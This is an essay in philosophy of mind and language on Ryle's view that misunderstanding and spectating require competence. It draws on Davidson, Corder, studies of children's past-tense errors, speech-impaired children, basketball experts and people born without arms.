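Stephen Hetherington reverses the intellectualist's proposal by arguing that knowing a fact is a kind of knowing how. In *Practising to Know*, Hetherington and Lai (2012) call this view practicalism and find some support for it in the *Analects* of Confucius. According to practicalism, knowing that you are sitting on a chair consists in knowing how to do things such as answer questions about where you are sitting, draw inferences from the answer, and adjust your body to the chair.

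Like Stalnaker's view, this one implies that the textbook student does not fully know what *sloman* means. It also casts doubt on Ryle's claim that nobody partly knows a fact. A boy might say that Sussex is a county when asked, but leave it out when he lists the counties and look puzzled when someone mentions its county council. A practicalist could say that he partly knows that Sussex is a county.

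Practicalism is hard to combine with Löwenstein's account. If knowing how requires knowledge of facts, and knowing a fact consists in knowing how, each depends on the other. The philosopher B. J. C. Madison, reviewing Hetherington's book on the subject, found practicalism more plausible when put in terms of abilities rather than knowing how. That version avoids the circle but gives up the claim that one kind of *knowledge* explains the other.

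Ryle also thought that knowing a fact is a capacity, as John Cook Wilson had before him. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, examines where they differed. Cook Wilson held that someone who knows a fact has the capacity to apprehend it, or have it consciously in view. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle rejected such acts of apprehending and argued that people exercise their knowledge in many ways.

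Longworth replies that a capacity can show itself in many ways and still have one basic exercise. A hard object resists being deformed, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. The resistance is basic because it explains the other two. A person also doesn't have to apprehend a fact each time she acts on it, just as someone who can lift fifty kilograms uses that capacity to lift twenty-five without first lifting fifty. Longworth finds Ryle's arguments against Cook Wilson unconvincing but leaves open which of them was right.

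The distinction between basic and further exercises also helps explain how mistakes can depend on knowledge. Ryle called knowing a capacity to get things right and believing a mere tendency, which leads to success only if the belief happens to be true. The learner's knowledge that *zamok* can mean "castle" is primarily a capacity to understand remarks about castles correctly. It contributes to a misreading only because this speaker is talking about a lock and the learner knows no other meaning to try. The bridge players' knowledge of ordinary leads misleads them in a similar way. A theory that treats mastery as a capacity to get things right can therefore explain such mistakes without adding a capacity to make them. This explanation does not show that the capacity has to be knowledge, since a lucky true belief about the word or the lead would have misled the learner or the players too.

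## Whether misunderstanding a language requires partial mastery of it

Ryle and his critics can all explain how a learner's knowledge of Russian leads him to mistake the word for "lock" for the word for "castle". Ryle also made the stronger claim that someone who knows no Russian cannot take a Russian expression in the wrong sense. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as misunderstanding, because people can fail to understand a remark in several ways, which require different kinds of knowledge.

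### Four guests at breakfast

Suppose four English guests are staying with a Russian family. One of them offers to go out for bread, and the hostess says *magazin zakryt*, "the shop is closed".

- The first guest makes no sense of the remark.
- The second mishears *zakryt* as *otkryt*, "open", and goes to fetch his coat.
- The third thinks that *magazin* means "magazine" and concludes that some periodical has closed down.
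- The fourth understands the words but misses the point. He thinks the hostess is telling him about the shop's hours, when she wants him to sit down and eat what there is.

The first guest has not misunderstood in Ryle's sense, because she has given the remark no meaning. The second needs some Russian, because he could not mistake one Russian word for another that he had never met. The fourth could have missed the point of the remark without knowing any Russian if the family's son had translated it for him, although he seems to need more Russian than the second because he follows the whole sentence. He only has to grasp what the hostess said and fail to see why she said it.

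The third guest is the difficult case for Ryle. She has clearly taken a Russian expression in the wrong sense, but she needs no Russian to make this mistake, because *magazin* sounds much like the English word "magazine".

### Misreading Russian without knowing any

She interpreted the word itself, and she may have felt no doubt about it. That distinguishes her from a visitor who pictures a castle because the speaker is pointing at a hill, though a defender of Ryle might say that she too was only guessing. She also passes the test that separated the club player's blunder from the drunkard's random move. If someone tells her that the Russian for "magazine" is *zhurnal*, she sees at once what went wrong and can say which word she misunderstood.

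A more promising reply is that she does know a little Russian. *Telefon*, *park* and *bank* mean what an English speaker would expect, so she can understand some Russian words correctly without having studied the language. Ryle required only partial mastery. But by this standard, nearly every English speaker has partly mastered nearly every European language. The reply also fails where two languages resemble each other by accident. In Georgian, *mama* means "father". A tourist in Tbilisi who hears a child call *mama* will probably look round for the mother, even if she has never heard a Georgian word before.

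In *Dilemmas* (1954), Ryle wrote that "only paths that can be kept can be strayed from." That is plausible if it means that *somebody* can keep to the path, but it doesn't follow that the person who strays could have. Ryle was discussing miscounting and miscalculating, where the person who gets the wrong answer could have got the right one with more care. But the tourist could have listened as carefully as possible and still thought that the child wanted its mother.

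Suppose a traveller with a Russian phrasebook asks a hotel clerk how things are, and the clerk answers *nichego*, which here means "all right". The traveller finds the word in his book under "nothing" and thinks the clerk is being rude. Knowing that one entry could count as knowing a very small part of Russian. But if all the translations had been printed next to the wrong phrases, the traveller would have only false beliefs about what the phrases mean, and he would misunderstand whatever he looked up. Counting those beliefs as partial mastery would leave the term "partial mastery" with little meaning.

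Mishearing a song is a different sort of error. Some English speakers hear the refrain of the Cuban song "Guantanamera" as "one-ton tomato". This is no misunderstanding if they know that the song is in Spanish and enjoy the coincidence. But a listener who believes it is an English song about a tomato has misheard it, and he needed only English to do so. He did not take the words for foreign ones, so unlike the guest at breakfast, he did not give a foreign word the wrong meaning.

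None of these people has to know the language in question, but all of them know some language and have long practice in working out what others mean. The guest relied on English and on the many words that European languages share. The tourist relied on what small children usually shout. Ryle's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Anyone who misunderstands an utterance must be able to interpret utterances, and must have learned something that suggests the wrong sense. The learner who misunderstood *zamok* relied on a Russian word he had met, but in other cases English or a general familiarity with how people talk is enough.

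Even this weaker claim is too strong if it requires mastery of a language. A dog that fetches its lead when its owner says "I can't walk today" has, in a modest way, misunderstood "walk". Still, the dog has learned what usually follows the word, and acting on that works most days.

### Errors that only a learner can make

Some misunderstandings of a language require some knowledge of it. A student of English who reads "I saw wood every Sunday" may think that the writer used to see wood. To make this mistake, he has to know that "saw" is the past tense of "see", so a complete beginner couldn't make it.

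Researchers have better records of errors in speaking than of errors in understanding. English-speaking children say "goed", "comed" and "holded". As Marcus (1996) notes in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, parents almost never use these forms, so the children cannot simply be imitating them. They have picked up the regular past-tense ending and added it to some of the about 180 verbs that do not take it. They also add it to verbs they have made up, as in "broomed". If an experimenter tells them about a man who likes to "rick" and did the same thing yesterday, they readily say he "ricked".

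In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and colleagues analysed 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in the everyday speech of 83 children. The median rate of overregularization errors, such as "goed" for "went", was only 2.5 per cent, and it stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. The children used the irregular forms correctly for a long period before their first error. The errors began when they started to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably, instead of saying things like "Yesterday I walk".

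This timing supports a limited version of Ryle's view. A child cannot put the "-ed" ending on the wrong verb until she has learned it, so she begins to say "comed" because her English has improved.

The rate varied a good deal from child to child. In *Overregularization* (1990), an earlier version of the study with 69 children, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues gave separate figures for four children whose speech they could follow over time.

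| Child | Correct irregular forms | Errors such as "goed" | Overall error rate | Rate in the worst month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,774 | 49 | 2% | 6% |
| Sarah | 1,993 | 64 | 3% | 12% |
| Eve | 302 | 24 | 7% | 21% |
| Abe | 1,676 | 511 | 23% | 50% |

Even Abe, who made far more errors than the others, said "went" 113 times, against 53 times for "goed" and four for "wented". Marcus and colleagues explain such mixtures by proposing that children remember irregular forms one by one and also have a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Recalling "went" blocks the rule, but when a child fails to recall it, the rule applies and she says "goed". This explanation fits their finding that the more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child got it wrong.

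#### Errors and slips

On this account "goed" resembles an adult's slip of the tongue, because the child knows the right word but fails to retrieve it. In *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (1967), the applied linguist S. Pit Corder thought that teachers should distinguish such slips, which he called "mistakes", from "errors". Mistakes are due to tiredness, strong feeling or a lapse of memory, and speakers can usually correct them as soon as they notice them. Errors are systematic and show the learner's current version of the language, which Corder called "transitional competence". A correct sentence is weaker evidence of this competence than an error, because the learner may only be repeating what he has heard.

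Corder's distinction between mistakes and errors helps with the two remarks about mistakes that Ryle never reconciled. The boy who carelessly ties a granny-knot makes a mistake in Corder's sense, which is not an exercise of his competence. The learner who hears every *zamok* as a castle makes an error, which comes from applying the Russian he knows.

Corder admitted that it is often difficult to tell which kind a given failure is, and researchers disagree about "goed" itself. In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Michael Maratsos argued that overall rates of over-regularization would be low for most children even if their grammar allowed both "went" and "goed". He also found evidence of long periods of substantial over-regularization in Abe, Adam and Sarah. An average can conceal this, because Abe got the past tense of "say" right 277 times and wrong only three times, but got the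 past tense of "come" wrong 54 times out of 73. If Maratsos is right, "comed" was for a time part of Abe's English, and so an error in Corder's sense. Either way, Abe had to learn the regular ending before he could say "comed".

Corder's view also suggests a different account of the guest's misreading of *magazin*. Linguists had commonly attributed learners' errors to habits carried over from the first language, and hers would be a typical case. But teachers knew of many errors that no one had predicted by comparing the two languages. Corder suggested that even errors due to the first language are better seen as part of exploring the new one, as the learner tests whether it works like the language he already has. If so, the guest has begun to learn Russian by getting a word wrong. Her misunderstanding comes before any mastery of Russian and may help produce it, whereas Ryle thought mastery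 came first.

#### A rule or a practical competence?

Children's errors are hard to explain as habits in Ryle's sense. A habitual performance copies earlier ones, and a child who says "goed" for the first time has probably never heard it. Ryle could answer that a competence, unlike a habit, extends to new cases. But a rule for adding "-ed" explains why so many of the errors take exactly this form, which the appeal to competence does not.

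Something other than a rule could explain the errors. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that a single network of simple connected units could produce first the correct forms and then the errors, as the share of regular verbs in its input grew. Marcus and colleagues found no sign that children's errors increased with the number or share of regular verbs in their own speech or their parents'. This is evidence against Rumelhart and McClelland's account of how children come to say "goed", but not against networks in general. Much larger networks now put invented verbs into the past tense, though nobody programmed the rule into them.

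If children do have such a rule, they don't treat it like a fact they have learned. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues reprint a conversation in which a child says that her teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult asks whether the teacher "held" them, and later whether she held them tightly. The child says no, she "holded them loosely". The child understood "held" well enough to answer the question but did not use it to correct herself.

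One would expect this of tacit knowledge, which guides speech but is of little use for anything else. It is less like the knowledge that an intellectualist ascribes to someone who knows how one could form a past tense. But the child is also a poor example of Ryle's intelligent agent, who watches for her own lapses and corrects them. The errors are good evidence that she has learned something general about English verbs, but they don't show whether she has stored a rule or is disposed to treat new verbs like old ones.

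### Mrs Malaprop's English

When Ryle wrote of a partial master of the Russian tongue, he assumed that there is such a thing as Russian, and that people master more or less of it before they start to talk. The American philosopher Donald Davidson questioned these assumptions in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*. His title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* who confuses words that sound alike. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and most listeners understand her easily, although no dictionary gives her words that meaning.

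Many philosophers and linguists had supposed that people understand each other because they have already learned the same system, which determines what each word means and how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. Davidson agreed that interpretation is systematic in this way, but not that people have to share a system before they speak. He distinguished a listener's *prior theory*, which is how she is prepared to interpret a particular speaker before he says anything, from her *passing theory*, which is how she does interpret him when he speaks. The speaker's prior theory is how he believes she is prepared to interpret him, and his passing theory is the one he intends her to use.

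A listener who has never met Mrs Malaprop expects "epitaphs" to mean inscriptions on tombs. That is her prior theory, and Mrs Malaprop doesn't share it. The listener sees that this meaning would be absurd, notices that "epitaphs" sounds like "epithets", and adjusts. Their passing theories now agree, so she has understood. But she did not learn this passing theory in advance, and she may never need it again. Davidson concluded that people who understand each other need not share what they learned beforehand, and that the passing theory they do share is not learned in advance. He wrote that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language has to be both learned beforehand and shared.

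He thought that everyone depends on such adjustments, because people constantly meet new names, nicknames and turns of phrase. His essay contains an example that he may or may not have intended. He writes that a listener who understands Mrs Malaprop must give "epithet" all the powers that "epitaph" has for other people. He has the two words the wrong way round, but a reader can still follow him.

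No strict rules lead from a prior theory to a passing one. Davidson says people get there by "wit, luck, and wisdom", helped by their own vocabulary and grammar and their knowledge of how others make themselves understood. This is close to Ryle's view that having general principles is not the same as being good at applying them. Davidson's theories describe what a listener can do. He did not mean them as claims about which propositions she knows or the details of how her brain works. He added that his account removes the boundary between knowing a language and knowing one's way around in the world.

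This makes the guest and the learner of Russian look more alike. Both start with some way of interpreting the speaker, which the guest takes from English and the learner from a few months of lessons, and both fail to adjust it. The learner is better prepared, but for Davidson they differ only in degree. His view therefore fits the weaker claim about misunderstanding better than it fits Ryle's.

Davidson's view also allows a person to misunderstand *because* she knows the dictionary so well. Suppose Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" and a visitor takes her to be praising some tombstones. On the ordinary view, the visitor has understood the words and missed what the speaker meant by them. Davidson held that on this occasion the words themselves mean a nice arrangement of epithets, so the visitor has misunderstood the words too, and knowing more standard English would not have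 helped her.

Speakers can't make their words mean whatever they like, though. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Davidson denies that Humpty Dumpty could have meant this, because he knew that Alice had no way of telling. If Davidson is right, Alice's puzzlement is not a misunderstanding. When the philosopher Keith Donnellan replied to a critic who had compared him to Humpty Dumpty, he used "There's glory for you" in the same sense and could expect his readers to follow, because they had the clues that Alice lacked.

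Davidson's examples show that two people can do without agreement on almost any particular word, but not that they can do without agreement on most words at once. The listener can correct "epitaphs" to "epithets" because she knows the second word and understands how the phrase fits together. A Russian who knew no English could not make that correction. Davidson himself says that what people learned earlier is essential to reaching a passing theory.

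He also considered two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate with no help. At the start, the speaker can only use a limited number of sounds, and use them consistently, for things he believes the listener can also see. Unlike a baby, though, each person already has a stock of concepts and can reason about what the other might mean. So people can come to understand each other without first sharing a language, provided they already know how to interpret someone.

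### Whether people could always misunderstand

Davidson wrote that a speaker can use any word or construction in a new way. It doesn't follow that the speaker could do this with all of them at once and still expect to be understood. Ryle accused sceptics of this kind of mistake, and he thought it absurd to suggest that people always misconstrue one another.

In *Dilemmas*, Ryle rejected the argument that our senses may always deceive us because they sometimes do. He used counterfeit coins as an analogy. In a country without coins, nobody could make false ones, and a would-be forger could only give away decorated brass discs. Where there are coins, forgers may be so skilful that a citizen suspects every coin she receives. But Ryle held that she cannot suppose that *all* coins are counterfeit, because there must be an answer to "Counterfeits of what?" By the same reasoning, any one reading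 of a remark might be a misreading, but not all readings could be.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. "Any of them may be false" does not entail "all of them may be false". In a lottery that must have a winner, any ticket may lose, but they can't all lose. Sometimes, though, both statements are true, as with coin tosses, where any toss may land tails and all of them may. So a sceptic can't infer that all readings may be wrong from the fact that any of them may be, but that fact doesn't rule out the possibility either. She might never have relied on the inference, and may just ask how we know that the readings are not all wrong.

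Perhaps all coins could be counterfeit. Suppose a new country publishes the design of its first coin, and forgers flood the shops with copies before the mint has struck any. Every coin in the country is then false, and Ryle's question of what they are counterfeits of has an answer, which is the coin in the published design. A forgery needs a standard that it fails to meet, but nothing needs to have met that standard. Similarly, a misreading requires a right reading, but perhaps nobody ever finds it.

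In the 1650s the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher published long translations of Egyptian hieroglyphic inscriptions, and they were almost entirely wrong. He knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, but he thought the signs were symbols of sacred doctrines rather than a way of writing ordinary words. Kircher misread the inscriptions even though nobody alive at the time could have read them correctly.

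The coin argument belongs to a family that was popular when Ryle was writing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* describes how mid-twentieth-century philosophers appealed to language to argue against people who denied that things such as matter, time or free will exist. They pointed to clear cases of the thing in question. The encyclopedia article *Paradigm-Case Argument* explains that they thought certain facts about language guarantee that there are such cases, and that other philosophers have disputed this. The forgers' country gives some reason to doubt it, because its people have the word "counterfeit" and know what a genuine coin would be, but there are no genuine coins.

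Ryle had a better argument in his examples of counting and proof-reading, which are about how people discover their mistakes. Someone may count the chairs in a room three times and still get the wrong number, but Ryle said that such a mistake comes to light when somebody counts correctly. A proof-reader learns that he missed a misprint when another reader spots it and he then sees it himself. He should admit that he may have missed a misprint in any proof he has read, but this is no reason to think that he may miss every misprint in every proof. Likewise, a person who argues from the misunderstandings she remembers is relying on the occasions when someone cleared them up. The guest at breakfast learns that she was wrong about *magazin* because she understands the explanation.

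Ryle overstated this slightly. If two people count the chairs and get fourteen and fifteen, they know that at least one of them is wrong, and both may be. Two scholars who read an inscription in incompatible ways are in the same position. People can therefore discover that someone has made a mistake even if no one has the right answer, though they can't yet say what the mistake was. The argument also works only against a sceptic who appeals to past errors.

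Ryle's earlier remark, that people learn to misconstrue only in learning to construe, does not depend on how people discover mistakes. To misconstrue a remark, a person has to give it some sense, and people have to learn to do that. A child learns by hearing words in situations she partly grasps, acting on what she takes people to mean, and responding when they correct her. If she misconstrued every remark, she would misconstrue the corrections too and have no way to improve. Eventually her parents would have no reason to say that she was giving their words any sense, right or wrong.

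A sceptic may object that the child has only learned to behave suitably. She might bring the ball when her father asks for it, and complain when he brings her the wrong one, while privately attaching a quite different meaning to "ball". Ryle would deny that this is possible, because for him understanding the word consists in being able to do such things. That will not persuade readers who believe in a private meaning behind the performance, but they must then explain what the child has got wrong if she never makes a mistake in anything she says or does with the word.

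Even if one accepts the argument from learning, it shows only that a person who misunderstands now must have understood something earlier. It does not show that she will ever understand anything again, since a brain injury might scramble the meanings of her words so thoroughly that she misunderstands everyone from then on. It also does not show that she must have understood something in the language she gets wrong. Kircher had learned to construe in German and Latin, and that was enough to let him misconstrue Egyptian for pages.

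Ryle added that misinterpretations are "in principle corrigible". Kircher's were corrected more than a century after his death, when Jean-François Champollion worked out how hieroglyphs recorded the sounds of Egyptian. He used his knowledge of Coptic and the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek.

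## Whether understanding a performance requires being able to perform

Champollion showed that he could read a royal decree in hieroglyphs without having to compose one. Reading and composing seem to be different accomplishments, but Ryle thought they exercise a single competence, and his account of misunderstanding depends on this. The bridge players who misread the lead of a low heart are following someone else's play, so their error is a by-product of knowing how to play bridge only if following the game takes some of the same competence as playing it. If a person could follow bridge without being able to play it, the error might come only from knowing how to follow the game, or from knowing facts about it.

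### The spectator at the chessboard

Ryle compared two people watching a game of chess, only one of whom can play. Both see the moves equally well, but only the one who plays can tell a clever move from a stupid one. Similarly, a person who can neither read nor speak Swedish cannot understand it, and someone who reasons poorly has trouble following other people's arguments. Ryle concluded that understanding intelligent performances of a certain kind requires "some degree of competence in performances of that kind". For example, a critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew, but whether she has studied psychology matters about as little as whether she has studied chemistry.

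These examples are weaker evidence than he wanted, because people normally learn to follow chess and to play it in the same lessons, so the spectator who cannot play has not learned to follow the game either. Testing the claim requires someone who has learned to follow a performance but has never been able to give one.

Ryle also argued that performer and spectator apply the same standards. A chess player watches for her own mistakes and for any luck she can use, and a competent spectator watches for the same things. The player invents the moves, while the spectator works out what they are for. Ryle therefore counted spotting a bad turn in someone else's clove-hitch as an exercise of knowing how to tie one. He wrote that execution and understanding are, roughly, "merely different exercises of knowledge of the tricks of the same trade".

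Ryle added two provisos. A spectator need not be able to put his knowledge into words, just as a chess player need not be able to recite the rules. A spectator also needs less skill than the performer, since a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. If spectators needed equal skill, nobody could teach anything, because a pupil could not understand a demonstration until he could do the thing himself. Ryle gave the example of a schoolboy, who can partly understand Euclid's *Elements*.

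The provisos make the claim more plausible, but the argument still fails, because two people can share a standard even if only one of them can meet it. A wine taster may agree with a winemaker about what makes a good claret, yet might be unable to make one.

### The coach who never could

Löwenstein, who otherwise builds on Ryle, rejects the claim for this reason. He agrees that a skilled person must be able to judge performances, including her own, but denies that this ability is enough for having the skill. He borrows the philosopher Ellen Fridland's example of a world-famous gymnastics coach who has trained several gold medallists to do a standing layout on the beam, a somersault with the body held straight. As Fridland tells it, the coach can't do one himself because he never knew how, not merely because he is now too old or too heavy.

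Teaching a somersault well includes judging the pupils' attempts. If judging them well were enough for knowing how to do a somersault, every good teacher would have the skill she teaches. The second proviso allows the judge to be a worse performer than the pupil, but this does not help because the coach cannot perform the move at all. Ryle himself said in his 1945 address that a man might sometimes give good advice without knowing how to behave.

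A defender of Ryle could point to the words "of that kind". The coach can presumably jump, balance and turn a forward roll, and perhaps these count as performances of the same kind as a somersault on the beam. But then almost everybody has some competence in gymnastics, and the claim rules out hardly anyone. If the kind includes only difficult moves on the beam, the coach is a counterexample. The notion of a partial master of Russian became too broad in the same way when it had to cover anyone who recognises the word *telefon*.

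Löwenstein accepts Ryle's claim for some activities. He agrees that a commentator who appreciates the force of Plato's arguments knows how to do part of what Plato knew how to do, because philosophy consists largely in using concepts. Using a concept and judging whether someone has used it correctly, he argues, exercise the same capacity. He finds the same connection in an example from David Carr, who thought it paradoxical to say that someone understands multiplication but cannot multiply. A pupil who wants to check that seventeen sixes are 102 has to do that sum or another that gives the same answer, whereas someone can check a somersault without doing one.

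### Following a game without a theory or a simulation

Ryle gave two arguments against the view that a spectator who lacks the performer's skill must rely on psychology instead. First, he compared inferring a player's hidden thoughts from her moves with inferring the levers inside a signal-box from railway signals. Engineers can visit signal-boxes and find out how levers and signals are connected, but on the theory Ryle was attacking, nobody can visit another mind. A person who starts from the connections in her own case is therefore like an engineer who has inspected one box and is guessing about all the others. Second, if people understood each other only by applying psychological laws, the psychologist who first discovered those laws could never have explained them to anybody.

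Stout compares Ryle's position with David Lewis's version of theory theory and Jane Heal's version of simulation theory. For Lewis, common-sense psychology is a large collection of platitudes, each describing what a person in a certain combination of mental states tends to do when she perceives something.

Stout places Ryle nearer to Heal because both base interpretation on knowing how, though they differ over what the interpreter thinks about. Heal's interpreter reaches a decision in imagination and then attributes it to the other person, assuming that the other is a thinker like herself. For Ryle, this is still an inference from the observed to the hidden. His spectator thinks about the game. When a woman leads a low heart at bridge, her opponents ask what the card could be for, and they need not imagine being her.

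Stout is mainly concerned with the objection that no way of behaving corresponds to a single belief, which many philosophers have thought fatal to Ryle. A man who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry, so an observer can infer the belief from his behaviour only if they already know about the desire. Similarly, an observer can infer a plan from the low heart only if they already know what else the player holds.

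Stout answers that an interpreter first grasps a person's behaviour as a whole. Suppose she knows that a man going out will take his umbrella if it is going to rain and leave it if it isn't. She can work out how he would behave with rain taken as given. If she then sees him behave that way, she can credit him with the belief that it will rain, and she can add further beliefs one at a time. This account also describes the misreading in bridge well. The opponents know what a player would lead from various hands, but they wrongly take a long suit as given.

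Theory theory can describe the mistake too, but Stout argues that its collection of platitudes would have to be infinitely large to cover every combination of beliefs and desires. On his own account, the interpreter must know how it would be appropriate to behave, given a certain outlook, but need not be able to behave that way. Stout says that she can follow and recognise a way of behaving and "perhaps even replicate it", and because of the "perhaps", his account is compatible with Fridland's coach. One can therefore keep Ryle's view that spectators follow the game rather than diagnose the player, but drop his claim that they must be able to play.

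### Children who understand speech but cannot speak

The motor theory of speech perception, which the psychologist Alvin Liberman and others developed from the 1950s, would support Ryle if it were true. According to the theory, listeners identify speech sounds by reference to the movements they would use to produce them. Ryle proposed no such mechanism, but the theory implies that a person who could never produce speech should have great difficulty understanding it.

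In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg published the case of a boy who had been unable from birth to coordinate the muscles used in speech. Stromswold and Lichtenstein (2017), in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, report that he cried normally as a baby but never babbled. Later he grunted as he gestured, and made sounds like yodelling when he played. His IQ was between 70 and 85. Yet he had no difficulty understanding speech, either in ordinary life or in tests. Lebrun, in *Clinical Evidence Against the Motor Theory of Speech Perception*, adds that he answered grammatically complex questions and obeyed orders played from a tape, so he had no face or gestures to go by.

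Lebrun also described adults who had lost their speech. Bandits beat a man called Joseph V. about the head in 1965, and the next morning he could not say a word, though he understood everything and wrote to his daughter. In the discussion printed with Lebrun's paper, Fry objected that such patients had once learned the movements of speech and might still have the patterns in their brains. He thought that only people who had never spoken were relevant, and that they proved merely that nobody perceives speech in only one way. This is a fair defence of a theory about how most listeners understand speech, but it does not help Ryle. He made a claim about what understanding *requires*, so a single boy who understands speech without being able to speak is enough to refute him.

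Stromswold and Lichtenstein found a second such boy, whose intelligence was normal. At two years and eight months he could make three sounds resembling consonants and two or three resembling vowels, but could not say any intelligible words. At three years and five months he took a test with 44 pictures. Many of their names differed by a single sound, such as "wake", "lake" and "rake". An experimenter read out the names in random order, and the boy pointed to the right picture for 42 of them.

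He made two errors, choosing a picture of a partly open door for "hall" and a picture of an eye with a tear for "sore". The words he confused do not sound alike, and Stromswold and Lichtenstein suggest that he misread the pictures or did not quite know the words. If he took "sore" to mean something like "crying", he misunderstood an English word that he had never been able to say.

They also tested 28 children aged three to five whose speech was developing normally. The children heard a word such as "snail", chose from four pictures with similar-sounding names, and later repeated the same words aloud. After the researchers adjusted for age, children who pronounced more words correctly were not reliably better at identifying them. A child misheard and mispronounced a word in the same way in only nine of 1,260 trials, for example by choosing the rope on hearing "robe" and later saying "rope"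 for "robe". A sample of 28 could easily miss a modest connection, and other studies have found one. Children who often say "wabbit" for "rabbit" tend to distinguish the two sounds less sharply when they listen. But they may pronounce the difference badly because they hear it badly, as many deaf children do.

Ryle has a better reply than Fry's, because he can say that speaking a language is different from moving one's tongue. He held that a person who argues silently exercises the same qualities of intellect as one who argues aloud. *Starting to Talk at Age 10 Years*, a case report from 2019, describes a child with a congenital motor disease who relied almost entirely on other means of communication before beginning to speak at ten. Such a child may have been putting words together for years before that. Lenneberg's boy may likewise have been able to compose English sentences in his head.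 If so, he had some competence in English and lacked only a way to pronounce it.

The tests measured what the two boys understood, so they do not show whether either boy could have composed the sentences he followed. The reply also changes the claim. Under the new claim, understanding English requires competence at choosing and arranging words, which a person might have without ever giving a performance others could hear.

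### Players, coaches and journalists

The studies of speech compare people who can perform with people who can't, but sport lets researchers compare people who have played a game for years with people who have watched it for years. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. Half of the throws went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, the earliest after about 400 milliseconds, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds. The viewers had to answer "in", "out" or "I don't know".

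| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

The players were clearly more accurate than both other groups. The coaches and journalists were not reliably more accurate than the novices, so their years of watching seem to have helped them little. Because the players' advantage also appeared in films that stopped before the ball had left the shooter's hand, Aglioti and colleagues concluded that the players were judging by his body movements.

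In a second experiment, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the part of each viewer's brain that controls the hand, and measured how strongly the hand and forearm muscles responded. A larger response suggests a more active motor system. Both the players' and the watchers' muscles responded more to basketball shots than to football kicks, so people who only watch a sport come to share some of the players' bodily response to it. However, only the players showed a response tied to particular moments of shots that missed.

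Later studies make the players' early advantage less certain. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action anticipation*, tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 men who were not athletes. The players did better only when the film ran until the ball was falling, which suggests that they were judging by its flight. Aglioti and colleagues, however, had tested professionals. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* cites several studies in which players had an advantage only on successful shots, perhaps because they tend to expect the ball to go in. This tendency alone cannot explain the 2008 result, because half of those shots missed and a viewer who simply favoured "in" would have been wrong far more often than the professionals were.

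Even if the finding holds generally, it concerns how *well* people read a performance. The journalists knew that the man was taking a free throw and what would count as success, but they could not predict from his movements whether the shot would go in. Ryle included such predictions among the exercises of knowing how, and he expected a champion to be quicker and surer than an ordinary player. The study supports him on that point, but it doesn't settle whether someone with no ability at all could follow the game.

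The wrong answers bear more directly on misunderstanding. A viewer who says "I don't know" has not interpreted the shot, while one who says "in" when the ball misses has misread it. The coaches and journalists misread more shots than the players did. They apparently misread more than the novices too, though that difference could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if a little expertise made people more willing to commit to an answer. But anyone can guess "in" or "out", so a wrong answer here doesn't prove competence.

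### People born without arms

Professional players have more experience of shooting than journalists, but they may also have become professionals partly because they were good at reading other people's movements. People born without arms provide a cleaner test, because their lack of experience with arm movements isn't due to their talents or interests. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* argues that if experience of moving is crucial for a task, people who lack it should do badly, so if they do as well as others, the task does not require that experience.

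Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied five such people in a 2016 paper. Some had no arms, and others had hands or fingers attached at or near the shoulder. They watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, in clips that grew longer until they could say what she was doing. All five did as well as people with ordinary arms. In a harder task, the actor appeared only as twelve moving dots that marked his main joints. Three had particular trouble with arm and hand actions here, but two did not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that people can interpret actions efficiently by sight alone, even in very poor conditions.

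They later revised this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), which added three people and compared all eight with the 27 controls from the first study. The eight again recognised mimed actions as quickly as the controls. With the moving dots, the seven who had legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm and hand actions, against 14 for the controls, but did as well as the controls on actions that involved the legs. The eighth person, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same hand actions in full view, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

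On their account, a viewer usually recognises an action by matching what she sees with a stored description of it. If the view is too poor for that, imitating the movement inwardly helps, perhaps because this keeps the movement in mind for longer. The ability to perform an action is then an aid to understanding it, and people need this aid most when the view is poor.

Some evidence suggests a larger role for bodily experience. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a pictured hand was a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people and people who had lost a hand. But someone born without a hand has also never seen that hand on their own body, so the errors could come from a lack of visual experience. By contrast, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require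 motor simulation* reports that people with faces paralysed from birth can recognise expressions efficiently. It also cautions that such people may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate, a caution that applies to all these studies. If so, the finding leaves open how everyone else recognises a smile, but it would still follow that nobody has to be able to smile to recognise one.

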